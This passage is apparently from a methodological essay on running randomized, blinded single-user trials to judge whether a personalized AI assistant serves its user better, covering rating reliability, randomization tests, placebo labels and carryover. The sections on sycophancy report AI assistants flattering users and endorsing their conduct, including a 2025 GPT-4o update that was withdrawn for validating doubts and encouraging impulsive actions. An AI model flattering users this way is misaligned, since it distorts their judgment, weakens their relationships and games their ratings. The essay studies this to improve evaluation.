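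If a user's repeated choices agree only 68 per cent of the time, a trial will understate her preference. Suppose each choice matches her settled preference with probability *q*, independently of her other choices. Two choices about the same pair then agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which is 0.68 when *q* is 0.8. Now suppose her settled preference is for the personalized version in 70 per cent of pairs. She will choose it in 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62 per cent of them. Her unreliable answers reduce its lead over an even split from 20 points to 12, so the trial needs more comparisons to detect it.

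The true value of *q* could be higher or lower. Some participants may have changed their answer only to "about the same" the second time, which the model counts as a full reversal. Others may have remembered their first answer, which would make them look more consistent than they were.

### Ratings with no preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers have worked hard on combining people's ratings without first asking whether the ratings express preferences at all. They sort ratings into four types:

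- **Non-attitudes.** The person has no view and answers because the task demands an answer.
- **Constructed preferences.** The person forms a view on the spot from whatever seems important at that moment.
- **Measurement artifacts.** The rating reflects a misreading or a confusing task.
- **Genuine preferences.** The rating reflects the person's real values or tastes, which may still be loosely formed.

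Ghafouri and colleagues tested the idea on PRISM, the 2023 ratings that PRISM-X later built on. They found 683 pairs of ratings in which the same person had scored nearly identical exchanges. In 136 pairs, about 20 per cent, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In 44 of these, the request, the answer and the model were identical. They classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine preference. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

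The 44 cases all came from pairs with large disagreements, so the shares describe only unstable ratings. The classification also depends partly on the subject matter. Ghafouri and colleagues define a non-attitude as a rating of something that gives no plausible basis for a preference, so all the unstable ratings of greetings and similar exchanges predictably fell into that category.

An inconsistent preference can still be useful. Someone who chooses A over B in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference for A that a developer can measure and act on. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences, where a person weighs legitimate considerations differently from one day to the next. They object to treating all variation this way, because some people have no preference to reveal, and others respond to surface features such as the wording of a request or the order of the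 answers. In another dataset, one person gave a harmfulness rating of 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to an equivalent request worded differently.

The 75 per cent argument is stronger for a trial on one user than for training a model. The trial measures an average effect over many occasions, so a user's preference for the personalized version three times out of four is the kind of result it is designed to detect. Non-attitudes also do less damage. If the user scores greetings at random, the random scores fall on both versions alike and dilute the difference between them without favouring either. Surface features such as headings or length remain a threat if they differ systematically between the versions.

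A trial with a single user also avoids a problem with surveys of many people. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another, and that repeating the question cannot reveal the difference because each person applies their own meaning consistently. With one user, only her meaning matters, but it has to stay the same throughout the trial, so she should write it down before she starts.

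Inattention does not fully explain inconsistent ratings, since Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks. A trial therefore can't avoid the problem just by choosing careful users. In the dataset with the reactor requests, demographic, ideological and psychological traits also did little to explain which users were inconsistent. The only way to learn how reliable a particular user is, then, is to ask her some questions twice.

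Experts' judgments can also be unstable. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine experts who scored business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. When experts rescored some proposals about three months later, 37.5 per cent of the scores stayed the same, 37.5 per cent rose by one point and 25 per cent fell by one point. The average rose by only an eighth of a point, which shows that an average over many judgments can be steady even when most of the individual judgments change.

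Lin and colleagues also asked the experts to describe their criteria, and used the descriptions to adjust a language model that predicted each expert's scores. Adding the criteria to basic facts about the expert's background made the predictions less accurate for seven of the nine. The experts may rely on knowledge they cannot put into words, or they may have given reasons after the fact that had not guided their scores. The small model, with 8 billion parameters, may also have made poor use of the descriptions. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about replacing a user's judgments of real answers with a list of what she says she wants. Most PRISM-X participants still agreed with their own general descriptions after two years, but general wishes can stay constant while judgments of particular answers vary.

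### When people reward an assistant that serves them badly

Perfectly consistent ratings can still be wrong in the same direction every time. Sycophancy is the best-studied example. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where an online community had judged the person in their position to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized that person's behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour.

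Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. They were also 25 to 62 per cent more convinced that they were in the right, and 10 to 28 per cent less willing to apologize or repair the relationship. In letters to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received endorsement. The letter analysis was exploratory, but it was based on what participants wrote, whereas the other results are self-reports. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair, so asking them whether it was honest would not have revealed the problem.

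In the conversations about real conflicts, sycophancy raised quality ratings by 0.46 points on a scale from 1 to 7. That equals about 7.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100, almost as much as the eight-point gain of the user imagined earlier. Flattery alone could produce her whole result. But Cheng and colleagues compared open endorsement with open criticism, and two versions of a commercial assistant will rarely differ that much. It is also less clear that sycophancy harmed the people who discussed their own conflicts, because nobody had established who was at fault, and some of them may have been right not to apologize.

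Sycophancy can bias return visits as well as ratings. Participants were 13 per cent more likely to say they would return to the sycophantic adviser with similar questions.

OpenAI met this problem in ChatGPT, which had a very large number of users. In late April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, and began withdrawing it within days because the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this addition weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

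OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before releasing it. Its small-scale tests track thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, which correspond to three of the five outcomes in the table. The results were favourable, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users' responses and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. Testing more users would not have helped, because the faulty behaviour scored well on these measures. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

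According to the later account, OpenAI had seen cases in which a user's stored memories made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory generally does so. If a user's memories have this effect, the personalized version will flatter her more than the generic one, and the bias will not cancel out when her ratings of the two are compared.

### Felt and measured benefit

People can also misjudge a benefit as concrete as saving time. In early 2025, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment that resembled a set of single-subject trials. It is reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen programmers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 39 per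 cent), yet the programmers believed, on average, that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

The slowdown result is out of date because the tools have changed so much. The gap between perceived and measured speed is harder to dismiss, because it concerns people's ability to judge how long a task would have taken without help. A user comparing two versions of an assistant has an easier judgment to make, since she has recently used both, but she still has to compare what happened with her memory of other tasks on other days.

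*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's attempt to repeat the measurement with newer tools, using 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Programmers from the original group now took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits 4 per cent less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to the condition without AI. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, and could not say how long each task had taken.

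Similarly, a user who has come to depend on a personalized assistant may save her hardest requests for days when she thinks it is switched on. She can reduce this bias by listing her tasks before she learns which version she will get, and by counting the ones she abandons.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) gave every participant the same task, speeding up a program that trains a language model, and randomly assigned each participant one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The outcome was the program's running time, so it didn't depend on anyone's impressions. A single user can't copy this design exactly, because she would remember the task the second time. She would need sets of similar tasks, divided at random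 between the versions.

Even an accurate measure of time may not capture what a user gains. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. For example, a researcher may build an interactive dashboard much faster than before, even though the dashboard matters little to the project. These were self-reports too, and METR's staff, who knew about the earlier overestimates, gave the lowest value estimates of any group.

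### A set of outcomes for one user

Every outcome is vulnerable to at least one of these problems, but using three together can offset their individual weaknesses. The cough trial described earlier also combined the patient's ratings with other measures. Suppose a project manager uses an assistant to draft reports and get advice on disagreements with colleagues. She could measure the following.

The primary measure is a daily rating. At the end of each day, she answers the same question, such as "How well did the assistant help with what I was trying to do?", on a scale from 0 to 100. Before the trial, she writes down what scores of 30, 50 and 80 would mean. A rating suits her better than side-by-side choices because it covers the use she made of the answers, though someone who mostly asks isolated questions might prefer side-by-side choices. To check her reliability, she can judge about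 twenty pairs of saved answers before the trial and judge them again some days later. If she agrees with herself only about half the time, her ratings are probably too noisy to support a trial of reasonable length.

**Endorsement after a week.** A week after each day of the trial, she looks at one report or piece of advice from that day, with no label showing which version produced it, and says whether she is glad she used it. By then she may know whether the report needed corrections or the disagreement got worse. Her answer can reveal advice that felt good at the time but turned out badly. It is still her own judgment, so it may miss harm she never notices.

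**Errors and omissions can be measured without asking her.** A colleague who does not know which version she used can count the factual errors in her reports. For advice, someone can check whether each reply considers the other person's point of view. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies did this less often. A program could do this check if it answers only that question, has no access to her stored memories, and its answers match a human reader's on a sample. It should not be used to predict which reply she would prefer, because automatic judges did this poorly in the memory experiment.

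She has to name the primary outcome in advance, because with three outcomes to choose from, one may favour the personalized version by luck. She then uses the daily rating to judge whether personalization helped, and the other two outcomes can only count against it. If her ratings rise by eight points while the share of work she is glad to have used falls from 80 to 65 per cent, she should not conclude that the assistant is better aligned to her. She should first reread the replies from the days she rated highest and look for flattery.

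## Randomizing and blinding a trial on one user

The project manager, who has chosen her daily rating as the primary outcome, sets aside twenty working days, in ten pairs. In each pair, she gets the personalized version on one day and the generic version on the other. A colleague tosses a coin to decide which comes first and switches the versions, so she never sees the schedule. The developer keeps the assistant's memory frozen throughout. She gives her rating every evening, even if she gave up on the assistant at noon, because leaving out such days would hide the assistant's worst results.

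### The randomization test

At the end, she subtracts the generic version's rating from the personalized version's in each pair. The differences are:

+8, +5, −2, +6, +9, +1, −3, +7, +4, +5

The ten differences add up to 40, so the mean is 4.0 points, with a standard deviation of about 4.1. She rated the personalized version higher in eight of the ten pairs. But her ratings vary from day to day whichever version she uses, and the coin flips may have happened to put the personalized version on her better days.

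A randomization test measures how easily that could have happened. Suppose the version made no difference, so that each day's rating would have been the same under either one. Her two ratings in the first pair would still have been eight points apart, and the coin would have decided only whether the difference counted as +8 or −8. The same goes for the other nine pairs. Ten tosses can produce 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 patterns of plus and minus signs, all equally likely, and the test counts how many of them give a total of at least 40.

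If every sign is plus, the total is 50. Changing a sign to minus lowers the total by twice the size of its difference, so the total stays at 40 or above only if the differences with a minus sign add up to five or less.

| Differences with a minus sign | Total | Number of patterns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 1 |
| 1 | 48 | 1 |
| 2 | 46 | 1 |
| 3, or 1 and 2 | 44 | 2 |
| 4, or 1 and 3 | 42 | 2 |
| Either of the 5s, or 1 and 4, or 2 and 3 | 40 | 4 |

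Eleven patterns qualify, including the one that occurred, so the p-value is 11/1,024, or about 0.011. This value is one-sided because it includes only results that favour the personalized version. If she also wants to test whether personalization made things worse, she must count the eleven mirror-image patterns too, which gives a two-sided value of 0.021. She should choose between the two before the trial.

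She can use the same count to see how small the benefit might be. If personalization always added exactly one point, subtracting one from each difference would leave only the effect of chance. Repeating the count on the reduced differences gives 32 patterns, or p = 0.031. Subtracting two instead gives 90 patterns, or p = 0.088. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, she can therefore rule out a constant benefit of one point but not of two points.

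The test assumes that the tosses were fair and independent, and that the analysis counts the schedules the tosses could have produced. It does not assume that ratings follow a bell curve or that one day's rating is independent of the last. De Carvalho and colleagues warn that conventional t-tests require independent measurements, and one person's successive ratings often aren't independent. Senn (2023), in *Design and Analysis of N of 1 Trials*, traces the difference to two philosophies. Most statistical methods treat the patients as a sample from a theoretical population, whereas a randomization test treats them as fixed and considers only how the assignment could have turned out differently. That suits a trial on one user, since nobody drew her or her twenty days from a population, but it also means that the p-value applies only to those twenty days.

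A small p-value is evidence against the hypothesis that the version never mattered. It is not evidence that personalization helped every day, and it could also arise if one day's version affected the next day's rating.

The number of pairs limits how small the p-value can be. Only one of the 2<sup>n</sup> possible patterns of wins and losses is a win in every pair, so *n* pairs cannot give a one-sided p-value below 1/2<sup>n</sup>. With four pairs, the limit is 1/16, or about 0.06, so even four wins cannot reach the 5 per cent threshold, however large the differences are. Ten pairs lower the limit to about 0.001, although detecting a modest effect may take more than ten.

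### Responses, conversations, days or weeks

She could also have switched versions more or less often than once a day.

| Unit | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Single response | Which of two answers to the same request she prefers | How an answer affects the rest of the conversation |
| Conversation | Whether a version helped with one problem | Work that continues from one conversation to the next |
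| Day | How well a version served her across a mixture of tasks | Effects that take longer than a day to appear |
| Week | Changes in her habits, and mistakes that surface later | Little in principle, but each comparison takes two weeks |

Short units provide more comparisons. If she has five conversations a day, randomizing conversations would give her fifty pairs in twenty days, while randomizing days would give her ten. But she might close a disappointing conversation and open another in the hope of getting the other version, and an afternoon conversation often continues the morning's work. If she randomized weeks, ten pairs would take twenty weeks, and the developer might replace the underlying model before she finished.

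The analysis has to use the same unit as the coin toss. If she rates five conversations a day but the version changes only between days, she still has ten pairs, not fifty. The glucose experiment described earlier had the same limitation.

Long units can also hide differences. Liang and Recht (2023), in *Randomization Inference When N Equals One*, imagine two treatments given for two days each. One produces a benefit of 1 on the first day and 2 on the second, and the other 0 and then 2. A researcher who measured only at the end of the second day would find them equal, although a patient in pain would prefer the one that worked sooner.

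Liang and Recht propose tossing a coin at every time step and estimating the lingering effects instead of waiting for them to fade. They mention that online services already do something similar, switching a customer between versions of an app every 30 minutes. If the unit is a day, their model of the rating on day *t* is

y<sub>t</sub> = g<sub>0</sub>x<sub>t</sub> + g<sub>1</sub>x<sub>t−1</sub> + g<sub>2</sub>x<sub>t−2</sub> + … + e<sub>t</sub>

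Here x<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the user had the personalized version on day *t* and 0 if she had the generic one. The effect on the same day's rating is g<sub>0</sub>, the effect on the next day's rating is g<sub>1</sub>, and so on. The term e<sub>t</sub> covers everything else that influences the rating. It may include a trend, provided that the choice of version does not affect it.

To estimate g<sub>0</sub>, she gives each day's rating a plus sign if she had the personalized version that day and a minus sign if she did not. She adds up the signed ratings and multiplies the sum by 2/*T*, where *T* is the number of days. To estimate g<sub>1</sub>, she repeats the calculation but gives each rating the sign from the day before. The coin tosses are independent, so the other terms cancel out on average. Adding the first few of these estimates gives the approximate benefit of leaving personalization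 on. Liang and Recht also derive confidence intervals, which are valid in long trials if the effects fade quickly enough.

A simulation compared two drugs over 35 days. One drug was twice as strong as the other, and the effects of both halved every day. With daily random switching, the average estimate of the immediate difference was 1.03 times its standard deviation. With a conventional design that left five days between treatments, the ratio was 0.83. Fast switching was therefore at least as precise, but with ratios this close to one, neither design would have established a difference between the drugs in 35 days.

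The model assumes that effects add up and that the person responds the same way throughout, which is doubtful if the assistant keeps learning. Liang and Recht tested their intervals on simulations of 200 to 5,000 time steps, far more than the project manager's twenty days. For a trial as short as hers, random pairs and a randomization test are safer.

### Lucky guesses and informed guesses

Even when the order is random, a user can still rate the versions according to what she believes about them. Senn (1993), in *Suspended Judgment n-of-1 Trials*, gives the example of a patient who knows that he will receive a drug in three periods and a placebo in three, in random order. He guesses the order, happens to be right, and reports high scores whenever he thinks he is on the drug. His scores are 2.94, 2.99 and 3.11 on the drug and 2.04, 2.12 and 2.05 on the placebo. A t-test gives a p-value of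 about 0.0001, even if the drug had no effect.

Three drug periods and three placebo periods can be arranged in only 20 orders, so his hunch had a 1 in 20 chance of being right by luck. A randomization test on the same scores also gives a p-value of 1/20. This is much weaker evidence than the t-test suggests, because the randomization test takes into account how few orders were possible.

As Senn points out, a person who knows how the order was drawn can guess the whole order with a probability of at least one divided by the number of possible orders. In an experiment by the statistician Ronald Fisher, a woman tasted eight cups of tea, four of each of two kinds, which can come in 70 orders. If Fisher had alternated the cups and tossed a coin only for the first, she could have guessed all eight correctly half the time. He explained the procedure to her in advance, so the result did not depend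 on keeping it secret. The project manager's colleague can be equally open about the ten tosses, because the chance of guessing them all is 1 in 1,024. That is also the smallest p-value the project manager's trial can produce, so the test already allows for lucky guesses.

The randomization test doesn't account for a user's knowledge of which version she is rating. If the personalized version greets her by name and the generic version doesn't, she always knows which one she has. If she likes the idea of a personal assistant, she might rate the personalized version a few points higher each day she has it, and the p-value would be 1/1,024 even if the adaptation gave her no better help. Pairing makes this slightly worse, because recognizing the version on one day of a pair also tells her which version she has on the other.

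### Two trials of statins

Patients who blame statins for their muscle pain face the same problem, because they know when they are taking the tablet and expect it to cause pain. *Statin treatment and muscle symptoms* (Herrett, Williamson and colleagues, 2021) reports StatinWISE, a series of N-of-1 trials with 200 people who had stopped taking statins, or were thinking of stopping, because of muscle symptoms. Each participant was assigned six two-month periods, three on a statin and three on an identical placebo, in one of eight possible orders. Participants rated their symptoms from 0 to 10 in the last week of each period.

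The 151 participants who rated their symptoms on both treatments gave average ratings of 1.68 on the statin and 1.85 on the placebo. After adjusting for the different number of periods each person completed, the researchers estimated that the statin lowered symptom ratings by 0.11 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a reduction of 0.36 to an increase of 0.14. Eighty people withdrew, about as many during placebo periods as during statin periods.

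The researchers also gave 113 participants their own results. Seventeen had averaged at least one point higher on the statin, and learned that it might be contributing to their symptoms. This was weak evidence for any one of them, because a randomization test on a single participant, with only eight possible orders, could not have given a one-sided p-value below 1/8.

StatinWISE had no periods without tablets, so it could not show whether the placebo was causing symptoms or the participants would have had them anyway. The SAMSON trial, reported in *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021), included such periods. It recruited 60 people who had stopped taking statins because of side effects that began within two weeks. Each received twelve monthly bottles in random order, four containing a statin, four a placebo and four nothing, and scored their symptoms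 every day from 0 to 100. Forty-nine completed the year.

Symptoms averaged 8.0 in months without tablets, 15.4 on the placebo and 16.3 on the statin. Taking the placebo therefore raised the score by 7.4 points, and the statin added another 0.9, which was not statistically significant. Twenty-three participants stopped at least one placebo month early because they found the symptoms intolerable. Researchers call this kind of harm, which comes from expecting harm, a nocebo effect.

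Many patients test a drug by stopping it and seeing whether they feel better. In SAMSON, symptoms fell as quickly after people stopped the placebo as after they stopped the drug. Howard and colleagues add that patients tend to stop a drug when they feel worst and restart it when they feel well, so chance alone makes stopping look helpful and restarting look harmful. A user who switches personalization off after a bad day makes the same mistake.

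The researchers had planned to calculate, for each participant, what share of the symptoms on statins also appeared on the placebo. This meant dividing by the difference between the participant's symptom scores on statins and without tablets. For some people that difference was near zero or negative, which gave absurd results. The average share was 2.2, with a confidence interval from −62 to 67. Pooling everyone's scores first gave 0.90. A trial on a single user has no other participants' scores to pool, so it should report differences in points rather than the share of a gain due to expectation.

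### A generic assistant labelled as personalized

The three kinds of month in SAMSON have direct counterparts in a trial of an AI assistant.

| SAMSON | Average symptoms | Trial of an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No tablet | 8.0 | Generic version, labelled as generic |
| Placebo | 15.4 | Generic version, labelled as personalized |
| Statin | 16.3 | Personalized version, labelled as personalized |

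The project manager would need blocks of three days instead of two, with the three conditions in random order within each block. Suppose her average ratings were 60 for the generic version, 63 for the generic version mislabeled as personalized, and 64 for the personalized version. Her belief in the label would add three points, and the personalization itself only one. Without the mislabeled condition, the full four-point difference would have looked like the effect of personalization.

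Nobody has to deceive her. SAMSON's participants knew that some of their tablets would be placebos, and the second and third conditions could likewise both be labelled "may be personalized". That label is true, though it will probably raise her expectations less than a definite claim would. She could also add days on which the personalized version is labelled as generic, to see whether it helps when she expects nothing from it, but this works only if she can't recognize the personalized version.

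Experiments on labels suggest that expectation can have a large enough effect to matter. *Presenting a sham treatment as personalised increases the placebo effect*, the study of the sham pain machine described earlier, comes closest to the middle condition. In its main experiment, with 85 people, pain fell by 5.8 points out of 100 among those told that the machine was tuned to them, and by 1.4 among the rest. The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they expected the machine to work, so asking a user what she expects may not reveal the influence of her expectations.

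Labels on computer systems seem to affect users' opinions more reliably than their results. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), people who believed that an AI was adapting a task to them rated their performance higher but did not make significantly fewer errors. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) found that the words "AI-assisted" raised expectations without improving results. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) summarizes a study by Denisova and Cairns in which players enjoyed a game more when they were told that it contained an adaptive AI, even though nothing in the game adapted to them.

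Expectation may also affect results somewhat. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, gave people a letter-recognition task and told them that an AI would either improve or worsen their performance, when in fact there was no AI. Participants did somewhat better when they thought one was present, whichever description they had heard, apparently because they took in information faster. If this holds more widely, a project manager might work a little better on days when she believes her assistant knows her, and even a count of her errors would partly reflect that belief.

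Other labels have had very little effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that they were talking to an AI changed their ratings of its warmth by an estimated 1.35 points out of 100, which was not distinguishable from zero. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found no change in perceptions from a plain AI label and a slight fall in trust from explicit warnings about sycophancy. But chatbot users probably already know that they are talking to an AI, whereas "personalized to you" is a promise of tailored answers. None of these experiments used that label on a chat assistant, so the size of its effect there is unknown.

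### When the personalized version gives itself away

A placebo looks like the drug, but a personalized assistant is harder to disguise because it is often meant to use information about the user. If the project manager asks for help with a difficult email and the reply mentions her dispute with the finance department, she can tell which version wrote it. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) describes assistants that remember the right fact but use it too often, too explicitly or in the wrong context. Tone can also reveal the version. *OP-Bench* (2026) compared replies with and without memory and found that those with memory were more deferential and agreeable, for users of many backgrounds. The instructions for using memory also included a request for engaging replies, which may explain part of the difference.

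In the five-day experiment on relationship advice, users noticed personalization without being told about it. Akbulut and colleagues report that people with a personalized chatbot felt it knew them better and tailored its replies more, by about 0.7 standard deviations for the version with memory and 0.8 for the version with questionnaire data. Yet they rated its competence and the appropriateness of its replies no higher than the control group did. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) similarly reports that people felt more influenced by an AI adviser when it used their personal context, but their ratings of its quality, likeability and five other traits did not change significantly. Noticing personalization therefore does not always raise ratings. But each participant in the five-day experiment used only one version. Someone who switches between versions can compare them, and may well react more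 strongly.

Blinding can still succeed when personalization is subtle. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) reports that participants could not tell whether they had a personalized or a standard chatbot. A developer could try to achieve this by instructing the personalized version to choose better examples and a suitable level of detail without mentioning personal facts. But the trial would then test a more discreet assistant than the one the user will have afterwards, so it would underestimate the benefit if she values being remembered.

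The project manager can check the blinding by writing down, after each evening's rating, which version she thinks she had and why. Many correct guesses could reflect the benefit of personalization rather than a failure of blinding. If her only clue was how well each version served her, and she assumed that the better day in each pair was the personalized one, she would be right in eight of the ten pairs, because the personalized version won eight. Her reasons are more informative, as are the two pairs in which she preferred the generic version. If she identified the personalized version even in those pairs, or wrote "it mentioned my sister", something other than quality revealed which version it was.

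If the blinding fails, the random order still protects her from crediting personalization for a week that was good for other reasons. The four-point difference is still evidence that she rates her days higher when she knows she has the personalized version. That may be nearly enough for deciding whether to leave personalization on, since she will also know about it in everyday use, although the part of the difference due to novelty or expectation may wear off. Her ratings alone can't show that the adaptation improved the help she received. For that, she needs the blinded error count described earlier, and someone must first remove any personal references from the reports.

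## Carryover: effects that outlast the version being tested

In the project manager's twenty-day trial, the personalized version scored four points higher. That difference is easy to interpret if each day's rating depends only on that day's version. But suppose that on Monday the personalized version works out a good structure for her weekly report. On Tuesday she uses the generic version, reuses Monday's structure, and rates the day higher than she otherwise would. The generic version benefits from the personalized version's work, and the difference between their ratings shrinks.

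### Carryover and three patterns that resemble it

Daza distinguishes carryover from three other patterns that can appear in one person's data.

| Pattern | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Carryover | An earlier version affects a later rating | She reuses Monday's report structure on Tuesday |
| Autocorrelation | Successive ratings resemble each other | A product launch lowers her ratings all week, whichever version she has |
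| Time trend | Ratings rise or fall steadily, regardless of the version | She gets better at writing requests, so both versions seem to improve |
| Slow onset | A version takes time to reach its full effect | A memory that starts empty needs a week of conversations before it is any use |

The five-day experiment on relationship advice, in which ratings rose whichever chatbot people had, also showed what looks like slow onset. Akbulut and colleagues found that willingness to take the chatbot's advice rose in every group. The group whose chatbot had questionnaire data started 0.39 points below the control group but rose faster. At the estimated rates, it had closed about half the gap by the fifth day, which a one-day trial would have missed.

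Piccininni and colleagues warn that researchers use these terms loosely and that the patterns overlap. A product launch is an outside event that affects several ratings, so it carries no effect of one version into the next. But a good day with the assistant might also put the project manager in a better mood the next morning, in which case the autocorrelation produces carryover. Suppose the personalized version adds 6 points to the rating on the day it is used, and 40 per cent of any change in one day's rating passes to the next day's. A single personalized day then adds 2.4 points to the next day's rating, 0.96 to the one after, and so on. With continuous use, the rating settles at 6/(1 − 0.4) = 10 points above the generic version's.

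### Carryover in the system and in the person

Some carryover happens in the software. If the project manager continues Monday's conversation on Tuesday, the generic version processes everything the personalized version wrote. What she types on Tuesday may also enter the memory the personalized version uses on Wednesday. The developer can prevent both by starting a new conversation each day and restoring a saved copy of the memory. Freezing the memory, as in her trial, has the same effect, but the trial then tests an assistant whose memory of her stays as it was on the first day.

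A user can't be reset between versions of an assistant, so the effects of using one version can carry over into the test of the next. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), an analysis of people's accounts of AI companionship, describes someone who began by asking for a cookie recipe and came to rely on several assistants for emotional support. Another person used a therapeutic chat every day for six months to make sense of social interactions, and then no longer needed it.

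The second case is a problem for a trial that switches back and forth between versions. If an assistant teaches its user a lasting skill, she is better off on every later day, including days with the generic version, which narrows the gap between the two versions.

The generic version can change her too. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, participants in the generic and memory groups felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice after five days of asking a chatbot. The group with questionnaire data did not show this decline. If both versions change a user in the same way, the result looks like a time trend and doesn't harm the comparison, but it does if one version changes her more than the other.

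Earlier ratings can influence later ones even when the effects of the help don't carry over. Chatters and colleagues point out that patients may remember how they answered in earlier periods. If the project manager remembers giving 68 yesterday, she may give 70 today without much thought, which brings the two versions' ratings closer together.

### One model, five answers

The simplest model of carryover adds one term for the previous day:

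Y(t) = b<sub>0</sub> + b<sub>A</sub>·A(t) + b<sub>C</sub>·A(t−1) + error

Y(t) is the rating on day *t*, and A(t) is 1 if the user had the personalized version that day and 0 if she had the generic one. If b<sub>A</sub> is 6 and b<sub>C</sub> is 4, having the personalized version today adds six points to today's rating, and having had it yesterday adds four, whichever version she has today.

If she alternates strictly, every personalized day follows a generic day and averages b<sub>0</sub> + 6. Every generic day follows a personalized day and averages b<sub>0</sub> + 4. The trial therefore reports a difference of 2. For any schedule, the expected difference is

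b<sub>A</sub> + b<sub>C</sub> × (p − g)

where *p* is the share of personalized days that follow a personalized day, and *g* is the share of generic days that do.

| Schedule | p | g | Expected difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict daily alternation | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Random order within pairs of days | 1/4 | 3/4 | 4 |
| Independent coin toss each day | 1/2 | 1/2 | 6 |
| Alternating seven-day phases | 6/7 | 1/7 | 8.9 |
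| Permanent use of one version or the other | 1 | 0 | 10 |

The project manager used random pairs and found a difference of 4, which is what this model predicts for a version worth 10 points in permanent use. But her result also fits a version worth 4 points with no carryover, or one worth 1 point if b<sub>A</sub> is 3 and b<sub>C</sub> is −2. Carryover could be negative if a good day with the personalized version raised her expectations for the next day. She cannot distinguish these cases from the average difference alone.

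The figures in the table are all correct because each schedule measures something different. She can use the 6 to decide which version to open this morning, whatever she used yesterday, and the 10 to decide whether to leave personalization on. The figure from strict alternation shows how her days would differ if she went on alternating, which she has no reason to do.

Alignment concerns how permanent use of one version compares with permanent use of the other. An assistant has to act as she would want over months of use, and its lasting effects are part of what it does for her or to her. An estimate that excluded carryover would leave out the skills she gains and the habits she might regret. Researchers at online companies have also chosen to include carryover. In *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020) aim to estimate the effect of deploying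 a new policy permanently. The smaller figure, 6, is closer to what a person needs if she turns personalization on for some tasks and off for others, because she makes the choice afresh each time.

### When yesterday's version changes the value of today's

The model so far assumes that yesterday's version adds the same amount to both of today's possible ratings. If it does not, the model needs an interaction term:

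Y(t) = b<sub>0</sub> + b<sub>A</sub>·A(t) + b<sub>C</sub>·A(t−1) + b<sub>AC</sub>·A(t)·A(t−1) + error

Daza shows that when a fair coin decides each day's version, the average effect of today's version is b<sub>A</sub> + ½b<sub>AC</sub>, because half of the days follow a personalized day. A coin that chose the personalized version 80 per cent of the time would give b<sub>A</sub> + 0.8b<sub>AC</sub>. The average effect therefore depends on how often she gets each version, even when the tosses are independent.

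Dependence on the assistant is one reason to expect an interaction. Suppose the personalized version always scores six points above her baseline. On a generic day that follows a personalized day, she is out of practice at explaining the background to her requests, and her rating falls four points below the baseline. In the model, b<sub>A</sub> is 6, b<sub>C</sub> is −4 and b<sub>AC</sub> is 4. Using the personalized version permanently would raise her ratings by 6 points. A daily coin toss would give an estimate of 8, and strict alternation would give 10, because being out of practice lowers only the generic version's ratings. In METR's experiment, some programmers held back tasks to avoid working without AI, which suggests that switching back can feel hard.

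Frequent switching therefore tends to underrate an assistant that teaches its user something and overrate one that makes her dependent, which is a serious fault in a test of alignment. Strict alternation cannot reveal the problem, because she never has the same version two days in a row. Piccininni and colleagues require a schedule to include each condition at least twice in a row.

### What the remedies cost

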